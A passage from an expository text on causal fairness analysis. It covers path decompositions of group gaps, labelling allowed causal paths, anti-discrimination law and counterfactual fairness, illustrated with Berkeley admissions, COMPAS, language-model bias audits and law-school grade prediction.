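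Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that the split is not unique and propose averaging the two orders. For Berkeley, the average direct part is 3.6 points in women's favour, and the average indirect part is 17.8 points in men's favour. Averaging treats both groups alike but does not remove the ambiguity. An analyst who reports only the average conceals that the direct part could be anywhere from almost nothing to seven points, depending on whose choices are used as weights.

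### The Fairness Cookbook

Plečko and Bareinboim turn the split into a procedure that they call the Fairness Cookbook:

1. Sort the variables into the sensitive attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome, and check whether hidden causes are known to link any groups that the template treats as unlinked.
2. Estimate the averaged direct effect and its 95 per cent confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of disparate treatment. If the interval includes zero, repeat the test among people with the same confounders, in case opposite effects have cancelled.
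3. Estimate the averaged indirect effect and the spurious effect. If business necessity does not excuse the variables involved, an interval that excludes zero is evidence of disparate impact, the American legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group.

The analyst has to supply the list of excused variables, which the data cannot provide.

With many confounders and mediators, few people share exactly the same values, so the analyst needs statistical models to fill in the frequencies. For the average of Y(x), Plečko and Bareinboim use

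(1/n) Σᵢ { 1[Xᵢ = x] · (Yᵢ − μ(x, Zᵢ)) / p(x | Zᵢ) + μ(x, Zᵢ) }

Here μ(x, z) is a model's prediction of the outcome, p(x | z) is another model's estimate of how common the attribute value x is among people with confounders z, and 1[Xᵢ = x] equals 1 for people who have that value and 0 for everyone else. The final term is the predicted outcome for each person under x. The term before it corrects those predictions using the errors made for people who have x, with more weight on people whose attribute value is unusual for their confounders. With enough data, the estimate is right if either model is right, a property called double robustness. A longer formula does the same for the nested counterfactual. To avoid testing a model on the data used to fit it, their R package, faircause, fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to the rest.

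The method divides by p(x | Zᵢ), so it works only if each value of the attribute occurs among people with every combination of confounders. If a group with one of these combinations contains no women, we cannot tell from its records how women in it would fare.

### Recidivism, salaries and income

For the nine-point racial gap in the COMPAS tool's ratings, the direct effect is how much White people's ratings would change if the tool treated them as non-White but their offence counts and charges stayed the same. The indirect part runs through those offences and charges, and the spurious part through age and sex. Plečko and Bareinboim trained an ordinary predictor of reoffending on the Broward County data and compared it with three methods designed to equalise the rates between groups. All three methods shrank the racial gap substantially but did not bring the direct, indirect and spurious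 parts to zero, so a court that looked only at the gap would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed 2018 data on US government employees, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women. The confounders were age, race and nationality, and the mediators were family status, education and details of the job. The averaged direct effect was $9,980 (± $1,049), the averaged indirect effect $5,126 (± $778) and the spurious effect −$1,675 (± $955). Subtracting the spurious effect, as the definition above requires, gives a total of $16,781. Adding it gives $13,431, much closer to the actual gap of $14,000. This is probably because their table of formulas for use with data gives the spurious effect the opposite sign to their definition. If so, differences in age, race and nationality narrow the pay gap slightly.

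The size of a direct effect depends on which variables are treated as confounders and which as mediators, as a 2026 reanalysis of the Adult data shows. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* uses these US census records, a common test set for fairness methods, in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to earn no more than $50,000 a year. With education as the confounder and weekly hours as the mediator, the direct effect of sex, averaged over the whole population, is about 16 points. This choice assumes that sex does not affect education. It also makes hours the only indirect route, so any effect of sex on income through something else, such as occupation, counts as direct. The 16 points are therefore not an estimate of how much employers discriminate.

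The same paper then reanalyses the data with different variables. The confounders are now native country and "relationship", which records a person's place in the household, and the mediators are hours and occupation. The gap of 17.4 points splits into a direct effect of −0.5, an indirect part of about 1 and a spurious part of 16.8, or 97 per cent of the gap. Nearly all of the spurious part comes from relationship. The paper takes this as a sign that there is no substantial discrimination.

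That conclusion is not credible, because the relationship variable includes the values "husband" and "wife". Treating it as a confounder assumes that a person's sex has no effect on whether they are a husband. The formula also needs men and women with the same value of relationship, but practically no women have the value "husband". Relationship reveals most married people's sex, so adjusting for it removes most of the difference the analysis was meant to explain.

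### When a language model supplies every mechanism

An ordinary predictor replaces only the equation for the outcome, so the schooling, income and age of the people it scores still come from the real world. A generative model can make up these attributes too. For example, a language model asked for a story about a White woman of 24 may generate her education and salary as well as whatever the user wanted to know. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the split to cover this case.

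The formula for computing the parts from records has three factors: how the outcome depends on everything else, how the mediators depend on the attribute and the confounders, and how the confounders differ between groups. In Plečko's extension, each factor can come from real data or from the language model. The analyst starts with real data for all three, then substitutes the model's version of the outcome, then the mediators, and finally the attribute and confounders, recomputing the direct, indirect and spurious effects after each substitution. The difference between the model's gap and the real one therefore splits into nine terms, one for each combination of an effect and a substitution. With an ordinary predictor, only the three terms from the outcome substitution can differ from zero.

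Plečko sampled 8,192 people from each of three American surveys from 2023. Two of the surveys, one on drug use and one on health, compare Black or Hispanic people with White people. The outcome is smoking marijuana monthly in the drug survey and diabetes in the health survey. Both have age and sex as confounders and education and income as mediators, and the health survey adds body mass index and exercise as mediators. The third survey compares employed women with employed men on whether they earn under $50,000. Its confounders are age, race and region, and its mediators are education, hours and type of employer. The table gives the real effects in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Plečko reverses the signs of the indirect and spurious effects, so here the parts add up to the gap.

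| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Diabetes | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Income under $50,000 | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The diabetes figures add up to a gap of only 3.2 points. Black and Hispanic respondents are younger on average, which hides much of their higher risk at any given age.

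Plečko gave a language model the known facts about a person and asked for a short story that mentioned the missing ones, to see how the model would fill them in. A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then extracted the missing values from the story. In a check of 140 items, its values matched a human reader's for 96.4 per cent of the items that the story made clear.

In the first substitution, the prompt contains every recorded fact except the outcome. The direct effect is therefore what an auditor would find by flipping the race or sex in the prompt, and hidden causes cannot distort it as they can in the survey analysis.

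Plečko tested ten open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. There are 27 effects for each model (three effects, after each of three substitutions, on each of three surveys). Plečko counts an effect as reversed if its sign differs from that of the real effect. If the signs match, the effect counts as amplified when it is larger than the real one and dampened when it is smaller.

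| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

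These shares exaggerate how much is known. Three of the nine real effects, including the 0.2-point indirect effect on marijuana use, are too close to zero to have a reliable sign, so calling a model's version of them "reversed" or "amplified" means little. Plečko also describes the shares as covering only the effects that leave the disadvantaged group worse off, but the percentages fit counts out of all 27.

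The individual cases are more informative, because they come with confidence intervals. In the health survey, the direct effect on diabetes is 5.7 points. It falls to 0.2 (± 2.1) with Qwen 3.5 27B's version of the outcome, so the model's stories leave out the extra risk that Black and Hispanic people face at the same age, income and weight. The indirect effect barely changes at this stage. It drops to about zero when Qwen also supplies the mediators (education, income, weight and exercise), and to −6.3 (± 1.5) when it supplies race, age and sex as well. The error in the direct effect therefore comes mainly from Qwen's account of who has diabetes, while the error in the indirect effect comes from its account of the mediators, which contributes 3.3 points, and of race, age and sex, which contributes 6.2.

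Gemma 3 27B reverses the direct effect of race on marijuana use. Among people of the same age, sex, education and income, Black and Hispanic people actually use marijuana less, by 3.8 points. The effect is −1.8 (± 2.7) when Gemma generates only the outcome, and it becomes +4.3 (± 2.9) when Gemma also generates education and income. Changing these mediators can change the direct effect because it is an average over people with different education and income, and Gemma's generated population has a different mix of them. Plečko concludes that Gemma stereotypes minorities as heavier users. The evidence for this is weaker than for Qwen's errors, because the effect is −1.0 (± 8.3) when Gemma generates the whole population. That range is compatible with a stereotype, its opposite or no difference.

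Plečko also tested whether models from the same family had similar effects, by adding up the differences between models' effects. Models from the same family were no more alike than chance would predict (p = 0.62). Llama 3 8B, for example, was closest to Ministral 3 8B, which comes from a different developer. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model holds for a larger or smaller model in the same family.

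A person must still sort the variables for each new subject, and the method covers only stories in which the model works from causes to effects. A language model can also work backwards, for instance by guessing someone's sex from their salary, but Plečko leaves that case to future work.

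## Deciding which causal paths are allowed

Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts shows how large each part is, but not whether any of them is wrong. At Berkeley, if there are no hidden causes, the choice of department can account for the whole 14-point gap between men and women. Whether the university may let that choice count is a value judgment. People express this judgment by labelling variables or paths in the graph, and the verdict follows from the labels and the equations together.

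### Two defaults

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to label a graph, which differ in how they treat paths nobody has considered. Under the sceptical default, every path from the sensitive attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through an allowed variable. Under the benevolent default, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a variable named as a proxy, such as an applicant's first name.

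Their definition of *unresolved discrimination* follows the sceptical default. A variable V exhibits it if V is not an allowed variable and some directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) leads from the attribute to V without passing through an allowed variable. V is usually the decision, but it can also be a feature that the decision rule reads, so an analyst can check the inputs for unresolved discrimination before building the rule.

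If no variable is allowed, the definition forbids every directed path from the attribute to the decision. This differs from demographic parity, which would still hold if two such paths cancelled out, and could fail without any such path if the attribute and the decision shared a cause. If the only allowed variable is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, the attribute may affect the score only by affecting repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues call this a causal counterpart of equalised odds.

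The benevolent default forbids only paths that pass through a proxy, so it seems to allow a direct arrow from the sensitive attribute to the decision. The graph for this default avoids the problem because its decision rule uses a proxy and other features but not the attribute itself.

### Department choice at Berkeley

In the Berkeley admissions case, sex affects the admission decision along two directed paths, one direct and one through the department. If the department is an allowed variable, only the direct path can be unresolved discrimination, and its estimated effect in the six largest departments is between zero and seven percentage points in women's favour. If the department is not allowed, women have grounds to object to the path through it, even if every committee behaved fairly.

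Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, state that the effect through department choice "is not unfair". Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, are less sure. They argue that applicants have some say in where they apply but none over the gender norms they grew up with or the scarcity of role models, so the outcome can be unfair even if no committee was biased.

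The disagreement is partly about who is responsible. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, suggest that the department path could be fair when we judge the college and unfair when we judge the society that discouraged women from some subjects. They add that the college would also be at fault if it lowered admission rates in certain departments because women chose them, since the arrow from department to admission would then itself be unfair.

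The labels also determine which statistical tests make sense. ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, because it had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23.5 per cent of White defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that people with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Chiappa and Isaac object that both sides judged the tool against recorded reoffending. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, race affects the record through an unfair path. A tool that predicted the record perfectly would then pass both tests and still reproduce the effects of the patrols.

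### The effect along forbidden paths

Unresolved discrimination is a yes-or-no property of the graph. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, instead measure discrimination as the effect of the sensitive attribute along the forbidden paths, and require that effect to stay between two limits, usually both zero. They call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". In their example, men and women score differently on a physical fitness test, which an employer may reasonably use to hire construction workers but not accountants. The same path from sex through the test to the decision can therefore be allowed for one job and forbidden for the other.

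To compute the effect, the analyst works through the variables in causal order. Each variable responds to the changed attribute along the forbidden paths and to the actual attribute along all the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a general definition on this basis. Write Π for the set of forbidden paths, and Y_Π(x′) for the decision when the attribute changes to x′ along those paths only. The decision rule is fair if, for every value x′,

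E[Y_Π(x′) | S] = E[Y | S]

Here S is the set of recorded facts the analyst uses to group people, and E is the average within a group. If Π contains only the direct arrow, the calculation gives the nested counterfactual from the previous section. Chiappa and Gillam apply the idea to one person at a time. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their attribute been different along the unfair paths.

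### A worked hiring example

Suppose an employer scores applicants on their years of education, the years they have spent out of paid work (the employment gap) and their last salary in thousands of dollars. X is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the background variables U₁, U₂ and U₃ average zero. The equations are invented:

education ← 15 + X + U₁

gap ← 1 + 2X + U₂

salary ← 10 + 2 × education − 2 × gap − 4X + U₃

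score ← 3 × education − 2 × gap + 0.5 × salary

The employer never reads X. The average man scores 62 and the average woman 58. Because the equations are linear, the effect of each path is the product of the coefficients along it, and the effects add up to the gap of −4 points.

| Path from sex to the score | Effect on a woman's score |
|---|---|
| through education | +3 |
| through education, then salary | +1 |
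| through the gap | −4 |
| through the gap, then salary | −2 |
| through salary alone | −2 |

An allowed variable removes every path that passes through it, and the remaining effects add up to the measured discrimination.

| Allowed variables | Effect along the remaining paths |
|---|---|
| none | −4 |
| education | −8 |
| gap | +2 |
| salary | −1 |
| education and gap | −2 |
| education and salary | −4 |
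| gap and salary | +3 |
| all three | 0 |

Allowing the path through education doubles the measured penalty for women, because their extra schooling no longer offsets the other paths. If we change the average woman's sex along the remaining paths only, she keeps her 16 years of education, but her gap shrinks from three years to one and her salary rises from $32,000 to $40,000, so her score rises from 58 to 66. If only the path through the gap is allowed, the measured penalty falls on men instead, even though the employer's conduct is the same in every row.

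The two defaults can also give different results when people agree about every variable in the graph. Suppose everyone accepts education and the gap but objects to salary. A sceptic allows the first two variables and finds an effect of −2, from the path that passes through salary alone. Someone who takes the benevolent view names salary as a proxy and adds up all three paths that pass through it, which gives −3. The results differ because two of those paths also contain an accepted variable. Labelling each path separately would settle the matter, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider this "tedious in practice".

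The term −4X in the salary equation means earlier employers paid women $4,000 less than men with the same education and gap. If salary is an allowed variable, the new employer may deduct two points from every woman for having been underpaid elsewhere. If all three variables are allowed, the measured discrimination is zero, although past discrimination still lowers women's scores. The new employer could reply that it did not set those salaries, much as the college could say it did not steer women away from science, but neither reply removes the applicant's disadvantage.

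A finer label would let the employer use some of the information in salary but not the rest. Chiappa and Gillam point out that some links in a graph carry unfairness only because an earlier link does. In this example, the arrow from salary to score may be harmless in itself, with the unfairness coming from the arrow between sex and salary. The employer could therefore add $4,000 to each woman's recorded salary before scoring her. But the employer would then have to read the applicant's sex, which creates the most legally suspect path, the direct one from sex to score.

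### The same decision for every applicant

Chockler and Halpern, whose regulator wants the same decision for each applicant and not just equal probabilities, state the requirement exactly. Let d be the data in an applicant's file, d′ the same file with some sensitive values changed, and f the bank's input rule. The regulator runs the bank's network twice:

1. with the inputs f(d);
2. with the inputs f(d′), except that every allowed input keeps its value from f(d).

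The system is fair if the two runs give the same decision for every possible d and d′.

In one example, a bank's input rule sets salary to "low" for women and "high" for men, and its network approves anyone who has a high salary or wants a small loan. The bank refuses a woman who asks for a large loan, but would approve her if her file said "male". The system is therefore unfair unless salary is an allowed variable. If it is, her salary stays low when her file is changed to "male", so the bank still refuses her and the system is fair.

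Allowing a variable can also make a fair system unfair. Suppose the input rule also sets impulsivity to "low" for women and "high" for men, and the network approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. It then approves everyone, because the men have high salaries and the women have low impulsivity. If the regulator allows salary and changes a woman's file to "male", her salary stays low while her impulsivity becomes high, so the network refuses her. The bank fails the test even though it turns nobody away. As with education in the hiring example, the allowed variable had offset the effect of another variable.

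If applicants in the hiring example typed in their own education, gap and salary, changing the recorded sex would leave all three unchanged. The employer would therefore pass this test whatever the regulator allowed.

Checking whether a system meets the definition for every possible file is *co-NP-complete*, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class co-NP. A problem is in this class if every "no" answer has a short, easily checked proof. Here, one file and one change that alters the decision prove that a system is unfair. A "yes" answer has no obvious short proof because it concerns all possible files.

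Chockler and Halpern prove this by turning a known hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula φ is true for every combination of values of its variables, into a question about a bank's loan decisions. They imagine a network with one sensitive input that is 0 or 1. The network approves every applicant whose sensitive input is 0, but approves those with a 1 only when their other inputs make φ true. The system is fair exactly when φ is always true, so a fast general test of fairness would also be a fast way to test whether a formula is always true. Known methods for testing formulas can take time exponential in the number of variables.

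Chockler and Halpern still expect the check to be manageable, because a regulator only cares about people who apply. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files, but a bank may have only 50,000 applicants. If the sensitive facts can take 20 combinations of values, the regulator needs about a million runs to check every applicant. Checking one applicant's complaint takes 20 runs. The argument is sound, but the certificate then shows only that the system treated those 50,000 applicants fairly. The regulator has to test again as new applicants arrive, as they recommend.

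### How the law sorts the paths

Anti-discrimination law also separates decisions that depend on the attribute from neutral rules that harm a group. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) matches these categories to direct and indirect effects in a causal graph.

| | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| Worse treatment because of the attribute | disparate treatment | direct discrimination |
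| Neutral rule that disadvantages a group | disparate impact | indirect discrimination |
| Defence of the neutral rule | business necessity | proportionate means to a legitimate aim |

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes the three steps that an American disparate-impact case traditionally follows in lending. The plaintiff identifies a policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender may then argue that the policy is a business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative. For employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires the policy to be job-related and "consistent with business necessity".

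Business necessity works as a legal test for allowed variables, and Chockler and Halpern expect banks to argue for variables on this ground. The meaning of "necessity" is disputed. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) explains that it could cover any policy that raises profits, or only a policy that the firm could not survive without. Chockler and Halpern borrow the example of a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the past. This preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. Whether university rank should be allowed depends on which definition of necessity one adopts.

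*PopResume* applies this distinction in an audit of résumé screeners. It treats education and experience as business necessities, and name and address as proxies. The audit used 60,884 synthetic résumés, based on US population statistics, and models from 2025 or earlier. Effects of sex or race ran through both kinds of variable in 53 of 120 tests, only through qualifications in six, and only through names and addresses in another six. An auditor who looked only at the combined indirect effect could not tell whether a gap was defensible.

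Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that, in Britain, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The aim must correspond to a real need, and the rule must be appropriate and reasonably necessary. Courts weigh the need against the harm and consider alternatives. EU law is broadly the same. In one of their examples, a shop sets a minimum height so that staff can reach high shelves. The aim is legitimate, but the shop could achieve it by buying a stepladder instead.

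Whether a causal path is allowed depends on the decision. Sargeant and Magnusson would let a home insurer use zip codes to estimate flood risk, but they see no legitimate reason for a university to use them to judge applicants.

Proportionality is hard to express as a list of allowed variables, because a variable is either allowed or not, whereas a court weighs degrees of harm and compares the rule with other possible rules. *Mind the Gap* (2024) makes the label somewhat more graded by distinguishing strong from weak business necessity. Under strong necessity, a path's whole effect is acceptable. Under weak necessity, a decision may reflect the path's effect on the predicted score, but the cut-off that turns scores into decisions may not add to that effect. Suppose a lender predicts that everyone in one group has a 51 per cent chance of repaying and everyone in another has a 49 per cent chance.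 A cut-off at 50 per cent would approve all of the first group and none of the second, turning a difference of two percentage points in predicted repayment into a difference of 100 in approval rates.

### Federal enforcement in the United States

The American disparate-impact doctrine now has little support from the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In the office's view, the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of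 intentional discrimination.

The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind those guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It has also revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for fair lending, has given up disparate-impact cases too, as Appel (2026) reported in August in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

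These steps change what federal agencies do, but Title VII still contains the disparate-impact test. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts do not have to accept the Justice Department's reading.

In causal terms, the June opinion replaces a sceptical default with a benevolent one. Under the three-step test, once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the employer has to justify the practice behind it. The opinion instead presumes that workplace requirements are job-related, so only irrational or arbitrary ones create liability. It also counts a practice as necessary if it is merely convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any variable an employer has a reason to use would then be allowed. In the hiring example, education, the gap and salary would probably all qualify, and the measured discrimination would be zero.

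### Direct effects and disparate treatment

Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the direct effect, and *Mind the Gap* likewise treats the doctrine as a ban on direct effects. This reading has some support in case law. In 1996 a US appeals court said the central question in an employment case was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser point out that this is the nested counterfactual that defines a direct effect.

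EU law uses similar language. *Fair Enough?* (2023) cites Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, as an example of a legal rule with a counterfactual element. The directive compares how a person is treated with how someone of the other sex "would be treated" in a comparable situation.

But a direct effect is usually an average, and Datta and colleagues note that a plaintiff must show that the employer would not have rejected her in particular if not for the protected attribute. In practice she relies on evidence such as remarks or inconsistently applied rules. Datta and colleagues therefore claim only that causation is the "core essence" of disparate treatment. In model B of the Berkeley example, the committee's preference for men lowers women's chance of admission by five percentage points on average, but this average does not show which women the committee rejected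 for being women.

Some direct discrimination also runs along indirect causal paths. Under a rule against hiring pregnant applicants, sex affects the decision through pregnancy, which makes the effect indirect in a causal graph. UK courts treat such a rule as direct discrimination because pregnancy corresponds exactly to being female. They have taken the same view of a state retirement age that differed for men and women. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that British law offers no general defence of justification in such cases. An analyst who labelled the path "indirect" would therefore look for a justification that the law does not accept.

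Intention creates another mismatch between the legal and causal categories. An American employer who adopts a postcode rule to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though race affects the decision only through address. Another employer might adopt an identical rule to shorten commutes. Both rules would have the same causal graph and equations, which don't include the employers' purposes. In Britain, intention does not matter for direct discrimination, so the legal and causal categories fail to match for different reasons in different countries.

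Some direct effects are lawful. British law allows financial firms to use age to price risk, so a direct effect of age on a premium is expected.

Finally, calling an effect "direct" means only that it passes through no other variable in the model. *PopResume* finds direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race. A screener could learn these only from something else on the page, and the paper suggests that the models inferred them from clues such as names. The paper also gives names a path of their own as a proxy, but it merges some variables with many values into broader categories before estimating the effects, so information in a particular name may still end up in the direct effect. An average direct effect is useful evidence of disparate treatment, but a court would still need to know what the variables left out and why the employer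 chose its rule.

### The objection that a graph justifies nothing

Critics can object that a labelled graph only records a moral judgment. Bhadane and colleagues observe that researchers use the Berkeley case to motivate path-specific definitions by assuming that the direct effect of sex is the only unfair path. An analyst who assumes this and finds no direct effect will conclude that the university was fair, but that conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. The method's proponents largely concede this. Chiappa and Isaac write that labelling a path takes careful ethical and sociological thought and may be impossible from a dataset alone, and *PopResume* describes its own sorting of variables as one option among several. Nabi and Shpitser take human intuition as their "gold standard", which is little help where intuitions conflict.

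The best reply from defenders of causal models is that the alternatives rely on the same judgments but make them harder to see. Loftus and colleagues point out that adjusting the Berkeley figures for department makes sense only if one already has a view about how department and admission are causally related. A statistician who publishes the adjusted rates has in effect treated department as an allowed variable without saying so. With a labelled graph, critics can see which variable was allowed and recalculate the result without it. Chockler and Halpern expect this to happen in practice. A regulator who receives a complaint could disallow a variable to see whether it explains the result, and groups who consider a certified system discriminatory could challenge the list of allowed variables in court.

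This is a good defence of writing the judgment down, but writing it down does not make it correct. In the hiring example, two people who disagree about whether employment gaps should count can use the equations to calculate how much their disagreement matters, but not to settle it. If education is already allowed, allowing the gap as well reduces the measured penalty from eight points to two.

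## Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness allows the sensitive attribute no influence on a decision, whereas an analyst who labels paths has to decide which influences to allow. A decision meets this standard only if the person would have received the same decision with a different race, sex or religion, including everything else in their life that would have changed as a result. *Counterfactual Fairness* introduced the idea for predictors, which are rules that estimate something about a person, such as a student's future grades.

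In the definition, A is the sensitive attribute, X the other recorded facts about a person and Ŷ the prediction. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute had been a′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every combination of x and a, and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Both sides concern the same people, those with facts x and attribute a. The right-hand side takes the same three steps as the counterfactual for the rejected Berkeley applicant, keeping each person's background variables, U, as they are. The definition assumes that it makes sense to imagine a person with a different race or sex, which some critics deny.

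Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that setting everyone's attribute to a or to a′ should give the same predictions on average. They rejected it because an average can hide opposite effects on different people.

### An eight-point penalty

Suppose scores on a school's entrance test follow the equation X = 50 + U − 8A, where A is 1 for members of a group that loses eight points for reasons unrelated to how well they would do at the school, and U is everything else that affects the score. An applicant with A = 1 scores 47, so her U is 47 − 50 + 8 = 5. If her A had been 0 and her U the same, she would have scored 55.

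A rule that admits everyone with a score of at least 50 rejects her, but would have admitted her if A had been 0. A rule that admits everyone whose U is at least 0 admits her either way. Any predictor built only from variables that A does not affect also gives the same prediction when A changes, because those variables keep their values.

Background variables are useful inputs because race and sex may affect nearly everything a school or bank records. Here U is the part of the test score that A did not cause. The school cannot observe U but can calculate it as X − 50 + 8A, which amounts to adding eight points to the score of everyone with A = 1.

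An applicant with A = 0 who also scores 47 has a U of −3, and the second rule rejects him. The rule therefore treats two people with the same score differently because of A. *Counterfactual Fairness* accepts this in an appendix, because the definition compares each applicant with the same applicant under another value of A, and these two applicants also differ in U.

### Three levels of assumption

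Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find suitable inputs. The stronger the assumptions, the more information the predictor can use.

- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not affect. The analyst has to know which variables these are, but nothing else about the model. Often there are few or none.
- Level 2 assumes that hidden traits influence the recorded variables with some randomness. The analyst chooses the traits from knowledge of the subject and estimates their likely values from X and A.
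- Level 3 assumes that each variable equals a part determined by its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the first part gives the error exactly, and the error becomes an input. The entrance test is an example.

Their algorithm, FairLearning, covers cases in which U remains uncertain:

1. For each person in the training data, use the causal model to draw several likely values of U, given that person's X and A.
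2. Train a predictor of the outcome on these values, together with any recorded variables that A does not affect.
3. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and average the predictions.

The causal model has to come from the analyst, and Kusner and colleagues advise treating its equations as provisional conjectures.

### Predicting law students' grades

"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The aim is to predict a student's first-year law school average from their college grades (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT), without bias by race or sex. The paper assumes that race and sex affect both inputs, so Level 1, which allows only observed inputs unaffected by either, leaves nothing to use.

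At Level 2, they assumed a hidden trait, knowledge (K), that is independent of race (R) and sex (S):

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + w₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + w₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

first-year average ~ Normal(w₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The researchers estimated the values of the lower-case letters and σ from the data. The predictor Fair K uses only the estimate of K. At Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, then gave the differences between the actual and predicted values to a predictor called Fair Add. They trained each predictor on 80 per cent of the students and tested it on the rest. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical distance between prediction and result.

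| Predictor | Inputs | Error | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | No |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | No |
| Fair Add | leftover parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | Yes, if the Level 3 model is true |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 | Yes, if the Level 2 model is true |

Kusner and colleagues tested Full and Unaware by assuming the Level 2 model was true, generating students from it, and changing each student's race or sex. Changing race shifted Full's predictions, and shifted Unaware's less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex barely affects GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. The two fair predictors did not need this test because they are fair by construction under their own models.

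The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models describe real students, and there is evidence against one of them. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, repeated the experiment and found that the leftover part of LSAT still differed between groups defined by race and sex (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), although Level 3 assumes it depends on neither. They found no such difference in the estimates of knowledge (p = 0.95). Fair Add's lower error may come partly from the information about race that remains in the leftover part of LSAT.

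More flexible methods can improve on Level 3's simple equations. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) uses one set of machine-learning models to predict the recorded variables and the outcome from the sensitive attributes. Another model then learns to predict the outcome's residuals, the part those predictions miss, from the variables' residuals. The method assumes that the effects of sensitive and other variables on the outcome are additive. It makes average predictions roughly equal across groups, but the spread of predictions can still differ.

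### Leaving the attribute out

The Unaware model ignores race and sex but is still unfair, because race and sex affect the GPA and LSAT scores it uses. Leaving out a sensitive attribute can even create unfairness that including it would remove. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer whose customers are more likely to drive red cars if they are aggressive drivers (U) or belong to a certain race (A). Aggressive drivers have more accidents, but race has no effect on accidents. In a linear version, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU.

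An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone charges members of that race more for nothing. If it fits a linear regression to both X and A, it gets

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

which does not change with race. The second term subtracts exactly what race added to X.

Ordinary regression finds the fair rule here only because race does not affect accidents. If it did, the regression would learn that effect, and predictions would change with race. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex directly affect law students' first-year grades, so the Full model is unfair for the same reason.

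### Department choice again

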